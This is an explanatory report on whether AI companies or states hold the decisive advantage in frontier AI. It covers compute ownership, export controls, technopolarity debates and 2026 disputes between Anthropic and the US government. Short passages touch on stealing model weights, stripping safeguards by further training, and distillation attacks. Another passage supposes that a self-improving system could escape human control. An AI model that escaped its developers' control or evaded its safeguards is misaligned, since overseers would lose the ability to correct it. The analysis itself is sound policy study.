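# Whether companies or states hold the decisive advantage in advanced AI

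## What would a decisive advantage in AI be, and who could hold one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, write computer code, answer a physics question and operate other software. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build such models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments own few of the computers needed for this work, but they make the laws that bind the companies and are also large customers. Which side is stronger has become a practical question because some researchers and company heads expect AI to become so capable that whoever controls it could override everyone else.

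### How developers make and run a frontier model

Developing an advanced AI model takes data and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. A developer first gathers a huge number of examples of text, images and sound, then cleans and filters them. During pre-training, a network of simple processing units works through the examples, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. These strengths, called weights, make up most of the finished model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

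Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, the developer trains it further on narrower material and rewards it for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. The developer then turns the model into a product by adding features such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests.

Customers usually send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs and sends back only the answer. The developer therefore keeps the weights and can refuse a request or close an account. Some developers instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Either way, running the model takes compute too, and newer models take more because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

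At each of these stages, someone other than the developer can gain some control over the model. Many developers rent their compute, and the owner can end the lease. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. A government can stop chips at the border through export controls, which forbid the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners or require a license for it. A thief can copy the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes them as the end product of a developer's entire investment, so a thief gets the model's capabilities without doing the research. The model's safeguards offer little protection after a theft, since a modest amount of further training can remove them.

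A rival can also copy some of a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 such examples, though the method needs an existing teacher and so cannot advance the frontier by itself. Three US agencies accused six China-based companies of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

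### Decisive strategic advantage

An overwhelming lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The holder, which may be a state or a company, could impose its will on all its rivals even if they combined. Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from using it. A holder that used it fully would create a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. The later definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder can get its way "across all levers of power" and, unlike Bostrom's, that it can keep that position indefinitely.

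An ordinary commercial lead is much smaller than a decisive advantage. A company with the best model can charge more and sign up more customers, but its rivals keep selling and may soon match it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) writes that leading projects in the historical cases he reviewed were a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

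Even a very large military lead can fail to be decisive. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Readers of Katja Grace's summary argued over whether it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once, and one objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. A decisive advantage is harder to gain today because several states can answer an attack with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Better drones or faster intelligence analysis would not do that on their own.

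Whether a developer has a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. A developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. People who urge their country to race tend to imagine a level at which the leader dominates everyone below, including a rival just one level down.

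New technologies normally spread, and a small group with a secret still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A developer that spends a hundred times as much needs a hundredth of the jump, and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in leases is much larger than the team in the 2014 argument.

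AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out a related objection as a dialogue. The objection is that if AI speeds up research, it does so everywhere, so one project could pull away only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Bostrom's chapter contains a partial answer, which depends on whether progress accelerates. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart, and capability, on some single scale, doubles every six months. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower. If the doubling time shrinks to one month and stays there for half a year, the same six-month gap comes to equal six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as capable without having to outpace the rest of the world combined. The calculation assumes that the follower cannot steal or copy the leader's work in the meantime, and that progress does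 not slow down as it gets harder.

Both assumptions are shaky. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that adding compute and data brings diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than advancing the frontier. They also point to the risk of theft. In 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five withstands the best-resourced state attackers. A state that feared defeat could also turn to sabotage or missiles. They accept that none of this is conclusive, because AI may strengthen defenders and self-improving systems could quickly open a wide gap. But they doubt that any human organisation would still control the leading system in that last case, and without control its builder would have no advantage.

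### Three powers over one model

Katja Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties would control different copies. Bostrom also distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it. Because capability and control can be separate, it helps to divide "advantage" into three powers.

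The power to build is the ability to bring together the chips, data, researchers and money that a frontier model needs, and to do it again for the next model, since a model that leads today will not lead for long.

The power to direct a model is the ability to decide who uses it, for what, and within what limits. A developer directs its model through post-training, filters and terms of service. A customer with a strong contract, or a government with legal authority, may also direct a model that it could not have built.

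The power to deny is the ability to keep others from building or using a model. It often rests on a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain or network that others must pass through and that one party can close. States deny through export controls and bans, but companies can do it too. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

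Different actors can hold the powers to build, direct and deny, as in this invented case. A company called Alder trains a frontier model. Its home government passes an emergency law that lets it decide who may use the model, and it allows only the army and the public hospitals. The only data centres large enough to run the model are in a second country, whose energy ministry can switch off their electricity. Alder has the power to build, its government the power to direct, and the second country the power to deny. The energy ministry could not train a model or decide how this one is used, but it can end the army's access overnight. It keeps that power until someone moves the model's weights to other machines, which might take a day if there is spare compute elsewhere and a year or more if there is not.

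To hold a decisive strategic advantage, a party would have to do three things at once: build more advanced AI than anyone else, keep control of it, and prevent rivals from catching up by theft, distillation or their own research. Smaller advantages require only one of these, and a party may be good at one and incapable of another.

### Companies and states are not single minds

A company's founders, directors, investors, employees and business partners may want different things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, sets out an unusually elaborate division of authority among them. An independent trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a single special share, will have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders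 generally, including the election of the other directors. Employees will vote only on certain limited matters. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carries no votes except where the law requires them, so a partner may invest heavily and have no formal say. The company must also weigh its stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose.

Readers can disagree about who is in charge even though these rules are published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left.

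"State" is an even looser word. It covers presidents and ministers, legislatures, armed forces, intelligence agencies, regulators and courts. Whether "the state" could direct Anthropic's models in 2026 depends on which part of the US government is meant, and when, because several parts acted at odds with one another. In February the Defense Department moved to cut the company off and to make its own vendors do the same. It used a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which bars the supplier from certain government work. By April the National Security Agency, which the same department oversees, was using Anthropic's strongest model, two sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). In August a federal judge struck down the blacklisting, as Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But a divided panel of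 the federal appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

China's government has more control over its companies. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, but notes that the technology firms' interests and the state's do not always overlap.

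### Earlier technologies began with public money

With several earlier technologies, a government held all three powers from the beginning. Segal writes that public funding and research drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The US Army ran the project that built the atomic bomb, NASA ran the Moon landings, and the Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Private firms did much of the work as contractors, while a public agency set the goal and decided who else could share in the result. The government's control of the internet weakened only when commercial networks took over.

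Frontier AI began in private companies. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison leaves out military spending, so it overstates the gap, but only a very large hidden budget would close it. Segal writes that developers understand their models' strengths and weaknesses better than regulators do, and that a breakthrough could take a government by surprise. A state that wants to direct a frontier model, or keep it from others, must therefore use money, legislation or orders to influence a company that already has the model running. Frontier developers now need data centres with tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. This gives states an advantage that Bostrom could not count on in 2014, when his chapter allowed that a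 superintelligent AI might be completed from openly published research by a small team that a government would struggle to find.

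## Have technology companies become powers comparable to states?

Scholars of international relations were debating the power of technology companies before chatbots were widely used. In October 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that it was time to think of the biggest technology companies as similar to states. Critics answered that companies are still subject to the laws and police of whichever government controls the territory where their servers are located. Other writers doubt that companies and governments are competing much for power, because they see each making the other stronger.

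### Bremmer's technopolar world

Political scientists call the world unipolar or bipolar according to how many great powers dominate it. Bremmer uses "technopolar" to include technology companies among the powers. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) quoted the central claim, that the companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. The owner of a social network or an app store decides who may enter, what people may do there and how to punish them, as a government does in its territory.

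In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer points to the days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and payment companies such as PayPal and Stripe followed. Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. No court or official ordered any of this. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) adds that the companies also gain power by supplying a growing share of the cloud computing, payment systems and telecommunications that governments need.

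Commentators also cite the companies' size. According to EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return*, Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026, more than the GDP of several countries. The comparison is limited because market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while GDP measures one year's output, and neither measures an organisation's ability to make people obey it.

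Powerful companies are also not new. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) notes that the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes. Bremmer argues that such companies ultimately worked in physical space and through governments, whereas today's technology companies created the digital space they rule. But the British government took over the East India Company's possessions in 1858, even though the company had soldiers and territory, which Facebook does not.

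Bremmer thought governments could rein in technology companies, because the companies' servers, money and staff all sit on some state's territory. Much depended on whether governments would do so. He sketched three possible futures. In the first, the internet breaks up along national lines and companies serve the states where they are based. In the second, companies free themselves from national boundaries and become a global force of their own. In the third, state dominance ends and a technological elite provides the public goods that governments once did.

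Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, extended the thesis to AI. Suleyman ran the AI developer Inflection AI at the time. Outside China, they wrote, a handful of companies decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where. The European Union had needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies, and AI moved much faster. They forecast that a few private businesses would largely determine AI's path for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. They therefore wanted companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, while states kept a final veto over policy. A government that can exercise that veto is still sovereign in the ordinary sense, so the proposal relies on a power that Bremmer and Suleyman say governments are losing.

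By 2025 Bremmer thought none of the three futures had quite arrived. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) begins with a case that seemed to confirm the thesis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Months later Musk refused to extend the service to occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian naval targets, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Governments concluded that depending on one company was dangerous, and the rivalry between the United States and China gave them further reason to take back control. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and subsidised production at home. These policies hurt Apple and Tesla, which had relied on open markets, while Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir profited from their long alignment with the US government.

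Bremmer was more surprised that several founders who had once hoped to make government obsolete then tried to take control of it. Earlier digital platforms had grown with little help from the state, but AI, aerospace and quantum computing need its backing to reach full scale. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, then led a government office that purged civil servants and collected federal data, while keeping control of his private companies. Bremmer likened this to a leveraged buyout. In China, meanwhile, the Communist Party had brought technology companies under its control. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* asks instead whether open societies can survive the fusion of governments and technology companies.

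The 2023 forecast has since failed a test. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department instructed Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it responded to the order by switching both models off for everyone worldwide.

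Bremmer's 2025 version is harder to refute. He did not include Anthropic among the companies whose leaders he described as capturing Washington, and a captured government might well treat its allies' competitors harshly. If the government repeatedly overrode the companies closest to it on matters they care about, that would be evidence against capture. Bremmer allowed for this possibility when he conceded that the industry's influence over Washington might not be permanent.

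### The case for the state

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, argued in a November 2021 reply to Bremmer that companies hold their power because states allow it. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes his main examples. Governments gave corporations limited liability, legal personhood and, in the United States, Section 230, which shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, and in an emergency people turn to them rather than to the head of Apple.

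Clifford's *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains* contrasts Bremmer's essay with Walt's claim that "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional". Digital space is harder to call optional now that few banks or armies could work offline. But the claim about physical space has become stronger, because a frontier model needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. Clifford made a similar point in 2021, arguing that semiconductors have to be made somewhere and that states had so far been effective at controlling where they went.

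In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022), Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, made a different argument against the thesis. He thinks capital often depends on the state, the reverse of the structural dependence that Marxists describe. Washington imposed controls on chip sales to China even though they harmed Apple and Intel. Elon Musk, who was supposed to be beyond the control of governments, needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had publicly endorsed the EU's new rules for online platforms. Drezner accepts that some corporations can exert power for a generation or two, but does not think this has transformed world politics.

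*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can gain control over a private network that spans the world. The explanation starts with how networks grow. Suppose that 90 banks send payment instructions through one messaging service and 10 through another. A new bank joins the larger service because it can reach more partners there, which makes that service even more attractive to the next bank. Private companies also centralise their networks because complexity is easier to manage from a central point. After years of such choices, most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, even if no government planned it.

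Each hub has offices, machines and managers that fall under some state's law. Farrell and Newman say that to exploit a hub, a state needs effective jurisdiction over it and suitable domestic institutions, such as a law that lets officials give the order and an agency that can carry it out. The state can then watch the hub's traffic for valuable information, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system behind international bank transfers, which differ in how far US jurisdiction reaches and in which institutions Washington has. SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012, and those banks could no longer easily send or receive money abroad.

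AI fits this pattern fairly well. Customers around the world send their requests to a few American developers, which must follow US law and can be subject to export controls. Ross Douthat's column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that if other countries come to use models made and regulated in America throughout their economies, the US government will be able to switch those models off.

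However, a chokepoint works only while the people it shuts out have no alternative. The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic after nearly three weeks, and Cody takes this as a sign that Washington could not easily sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. That may be right, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may have lifted the order because it had got what it wanted.

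Farrell argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the United States must prepare for a world in which it is no longer the only power with chokepoints, and cites China's hold on rare earths, a group of metals that much advanced industry needs. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) adds that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure.

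For Ukraine, which had no jurisdiction over SpaceX, the Starlink episode was a counterexample to state supremacy. The United States did have jurisdiction, but the Pentagon pleaded with Musk, by Bremmer's account without success, so the episode does not show what a binding order would have achieved. Farrell and Newman's theory gives power to the few states with jurisdiction over hubs, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that states in general remain dominant. Evidence against the theory would be a developer that defied a lawful order from its home government and kept operating, or that escaped the government's control by moving its staff and model weights abroad. A lawsuit would not count, because a company that sues one part of the state is asking another part, the courts, to protect it.

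### Power that grows on both sides

Commenting on Walt's reply for Boston Global Forum, Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the choice between states and technology companies a false dichotomy. He gave the example of China, which he said would matter much less in the world and could not govern so completely without its strength in technology.

J. Benton Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) describes how this might happen in the United States, applying Farrell and Newman's idea to the way Washington governs. In what Heath calls the Chokepoint State, officials increasingly organise government administration around controlling access to important goods, funds and information. They use that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. They rely on the president's discretion and avoid Congress, ordinary rulemaking and,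 where they can, the courts.

Heath's example is the June 2026 executive order that invites developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. The scheme is voluntary, and in Heath's view it had to be, because no statute supported a compulsory one and the courts would have stopped it at once. The White House therefore needs the companies' consent. The order offers them a say in choosing the "trusted partners" who receive a new model early, but doesn't define the term or limit how long early access may last. It also tells the government to design the scheme with AI developers, and mentions no other group. A company that has staked billions on AI can gain protection from newcomers and some of the state's legitimacy, while the White House gains influence over models it had no clear power to license.

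Heath admits that the order may come to nothing. An OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations, which seems to contradict the idea that insiders prefer the president's discretion, but Heath argues that a mandatory regime would only lock in the same insiders. If voluntary and mandatory rules both support his theory, the choice between them cannot test it. A better test is who benefits from the rules. Heath is wrong if small developers become trusted partners as easily as large ones, or if the leading companies give up control and get nothing in return.

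Singh and Reuel offer a broader scheme in a paper for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. They sort dealings between states and AI companies into four kinds, according to whether the state or the company acts and whether its action strengthens or weakens the other. They illustrate each with one main case:

| Who acts | Strengthens the other | Weakens the other |
|---|---|---|
| State | The second Trump administration loosens rules on AI and promotes Stargate, a private-led plan for up to $500 billion of data centres | The EU imposes audits, transparency duties and fines |
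| Company | DeepSeek supplies Chinese government services and follows official censorship | Meta's platforms carry Russian interference in US elections |

The Meta case is more complicated than the table suggests. Meta's platforms also let Russians read news that their government wanted to suppress, and Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot tell whether Meta undermined states on purpose or merely served as a channel for others. They also do not measure power or examine later effects, such as a government becoming dependent on a company's surveillance tools. Their cases show that all four relationships occur, but not that cooperation is more common than conflict or that it survives a serious dispute.

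### When a government and a developer disagree

Suppose a government wants to use a model for something its developer forbids. Under Bremmer's original thesis, officials would have to negotiate with the company much as they would with a foreign power, and would often accept its terms because they could not build a substitute. Under the 2025 revision, the outcome depends on who runs the company, because a founder with influence over the president could have the policy changed, while an outsider could not expect to.

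Walt would expect the company to give way once the government turned from persuasion to law. Farrell and Newman would first ask whether the government has jurisdiction, a legal instrument and control of something the company or its customers cannot replace. A government with all three should win even against a very rich company, while one with none should expect what happened to Ukraine. Heath's argument suggests a short public fight followed by a bargain, in which the company gives officials access or influence in exchange for a privileged place in the market. Smaller competitors and others excluded from the bargain would bear much of the burden.

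The disputes of 2026 do not fit neatly with any of these. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Fried, 2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow Claude to be used for every lawful military purpose. The government could punish the company but did not get the model on its own terms. In the June dispute, the government could shut off two models within hours. The state plainly had the power to block a company or its models, but its power to direct them remained in dispute, and neither episode gave it the ability to build a model of its own.

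The June settlement is the better test of Heath's theory. Fried writes that Anthropic reportedly agreed to give the government access to future models before public release. In return, it could resume selling what it had sold before June 12. That looks more like submission than partnership, unless early contact with officials later gives Anthropic an advantage its competitors cannot get.

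## Who has the computers, money and researchers that frontier AI needs?

Companies own most of the computers that frontier AI needs, and five American companies own more than two-thirds of the world's total. Governments owned the largest AI machines as recently as 2019. Much of the public evidence on this shift comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. Companies seldom publish such figures, so the group infers them from announcements, financial filings and electricity use, with wide margins of error.

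### Public and private machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the private share of total performance in a dataset of about 500 systems rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers systems from 2019 to 2025 that used chips suited to AI and, when they started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. Systems owned by companies counted as private, and those owned by governments or universities counted as public. A mixed category held systems with owners from both sectors and private projects for which a government had paid more than a quarter of the cost.

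By Epoch AI's figures, private computing capacity grew 2.7-fold a year over the period and public capacity 1.8-fold. If companies started with 40 units and the public sector with 60, then after six years companies would have about 15,500 units and the public sector about 2,040. Those rates imply an even larger shift, to a private share of 88% rather than 80%.

Both figures could be right. Each growth rate is the slope of a line through scattered data points, and the line need not pass through the first and last points. Small errors in the rates also compound. If the ratio of private to public computing had grown 1.35-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, companies would have ended with 80%. Machines with mixed ownership explain part of the gap, because the measured private share rises to 84% without them. Pilz and colleagues also give almost the same rates, 2.7 and 1.9, for the growth of each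 sector's leading machines, which need not match the growth of the sector's total computing.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so one large addition can change the shares noticeably. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments tend to disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share in 2025 was probably above 80%.

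In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which belonged to the US Department of Energy and contained 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 newer chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan, at the department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, was the largest known public machine and had 22% of Colossus's performance.

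Researchers measure the combined power of different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. El Capitan has roughly 44,000. A developer with a million could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, El Capitan could train one or two such models at once if the department used it for nothing else, and those models would still be years behind the frontier. Some governments may have secret machines that no public dataset includes, but one the size of Colossus would be hard to hide because it would need about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households use.

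Public bodies can also rent private machines, but this is getting harder for scientists as chip prices rise. The US national security think tank CNAS (2026) wants Congress to spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute.

### Landlords and tenants

Hyperscalers are companies with very large fleets of data centres, and most of them rent out computing to others. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, equal to some 5 million H100 chips, and most of its compute came from chips it designed.

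These figures come from a different method. Epoch AI uses each designer's revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia discloses the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from its largest customers, and Epoch AI splits that share among them with the help of analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. The results exclude unsold stock but include chips that companies have bought and not yet switched on.

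In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute, owned or rented, five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. Each estimate is a range meant to contain the true figure with 90% probability.

| Developer | Best estimate, in millions of H100-equivalents | Range | Main owners of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
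| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The estimate of OpenAI's chip count is among the firmest, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this capacity into a number of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the chips it added each year should resemble what Nvidia was selling then, and each kind of chip has a known power draw. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million chips.

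The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it depends largely on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. For Google and Meta, it is unclear how much of each company's computing capacity goes to its frontier laboratory rather than to cloud customers or to selecting advertisements.

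The best estimates for the five best-equipped developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were operating worldwide, so these five used well under half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, recommendation systems and scientific work.

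Cloud companies own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and some of them also compete with these developers. Google supplies Anthropic while its own laboratory, DeepMind, builds rival models. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of a newer site for up to $15 billion a year. Developers this large have some protection because a supplier that cut them off would lose an enormous customer. Using several clouds protects them further, though no single replacement could quickly supply a developer that needs a million chips.

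These figures are already old. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than OpenAI was using nine months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic were also adding compute faster than the industry. If they together had 20% of the world's compute and their share grew a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and not a forecast, since chip production may not keep up.

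### Why China's share is 15%, 5% or 10%

Epoch AI has helped produce three figures for China's share of the world's AI compute, and they count different things. The 15% comes from Pilz and colleagues, who assigned each machine to the country where it was located in March 2025, regardless of who owned it. They measured performance in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in AI training. H100-equivalents use the coarser 8-bit format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast, so a chip with no 8-bit mode counts for half as much relative to an H100. The same dataset contains 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The change of unit alone therefore lowers China's share from 15% to at most 11%.

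Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the figure of just over 5%. This figure covers chips bought by companies based in mainland China as of the end of 2025, after their share had fallen. It excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls.

Smuggling alone makes a large difference to China's share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The estimate combines evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, such as criminal indictments, with journalists' reports on how much dealers in China were selling. If the central figure is right, China's share rises to 8 or 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar result from a third method, based on customs records, which attributes about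 10% of the compute added since 2022 to China and 72% to the United States.

Even the best of these estimates may be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little about the clusters is public. H100-equivalents can also understate a chip's usefulness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly and is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models.

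The United States leads China in compute on all of these measures, but the size of the lead varies widely. The United States has five times China's compute by the 16-bit count and about seven times by the customs records. The five hyperscalers alone own about 13 times as much as Chinese buyers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one.

### Public and private spending

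The gap between $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research and $109 billion of private investment seems to have grown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. That one company's spending on compute alone would be about 15 times the federal figure for the 2025 fiscal year.

The companies that build data centres spend even more. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. OpenAI's rent helps pay for its landlords' buildings, so adding these sums would count some money twice. The sums also cover different activities, because federal research grants mostly pay for people and experiments, while capital spending buys chips, buildings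 and power equipment.

Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. OpenAI has an interest in looking indispensable, but the figures above make the comparison believable. Chinese developers have far less income to draw on. Epoch AI estimates that the country's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

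A rich government could match companies' spending on AI if it chose to. The US federal budget is several times the world's capital spending on AI. But CNAS judges that chip production began to limit the growth of AI compute in 2026, and new factories take years to build. Even with a trillion dollars for AI, a government would find that companies had already ordered most of the chips. To get computing power quickly, it would have to outbid them, borrow their machines or use the law to have its orders filled first.

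### Where researchers work

Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, describes how American developers recruit many researchers from China. The developers pay more, have much more compute for experiments and already employ other talented people. A government laboratory with little compute is therefore at a disadvantage in recruiting, even if it matches their salaries.

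A civil service bound by fixed pay scales also cannot compete with what companies offer top researchers. When Meta tried to catch up in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered them enormous pay packages, promised them industry-leading compute and personally delivered soup to some of them, according to Epoch AI.

A government can refuse a visa to a foreign researcher or forbid its own researchers to leave, but neither governments nor companies can easily make unwilling people do good research. Researchers who leave take much of what they know to their next employer. The United States' lead is less secure than it looks, because it depends partly on people trained in another country, who could stop coming.

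### From the developer to the chip factory

The supply chain behind Anthropic's Claude has several owners. At the end of 2025, much of Anthropic's computing took place at Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic trains and runs the model, while Amazon owns the building and designed the chips. Like Nvidia and Google, Amazon relies on outside factories to make its chips, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the leading chip designers' use of three scarce inputs: the most advanced processors, fast memory, and the packaging that joins them into one unit.

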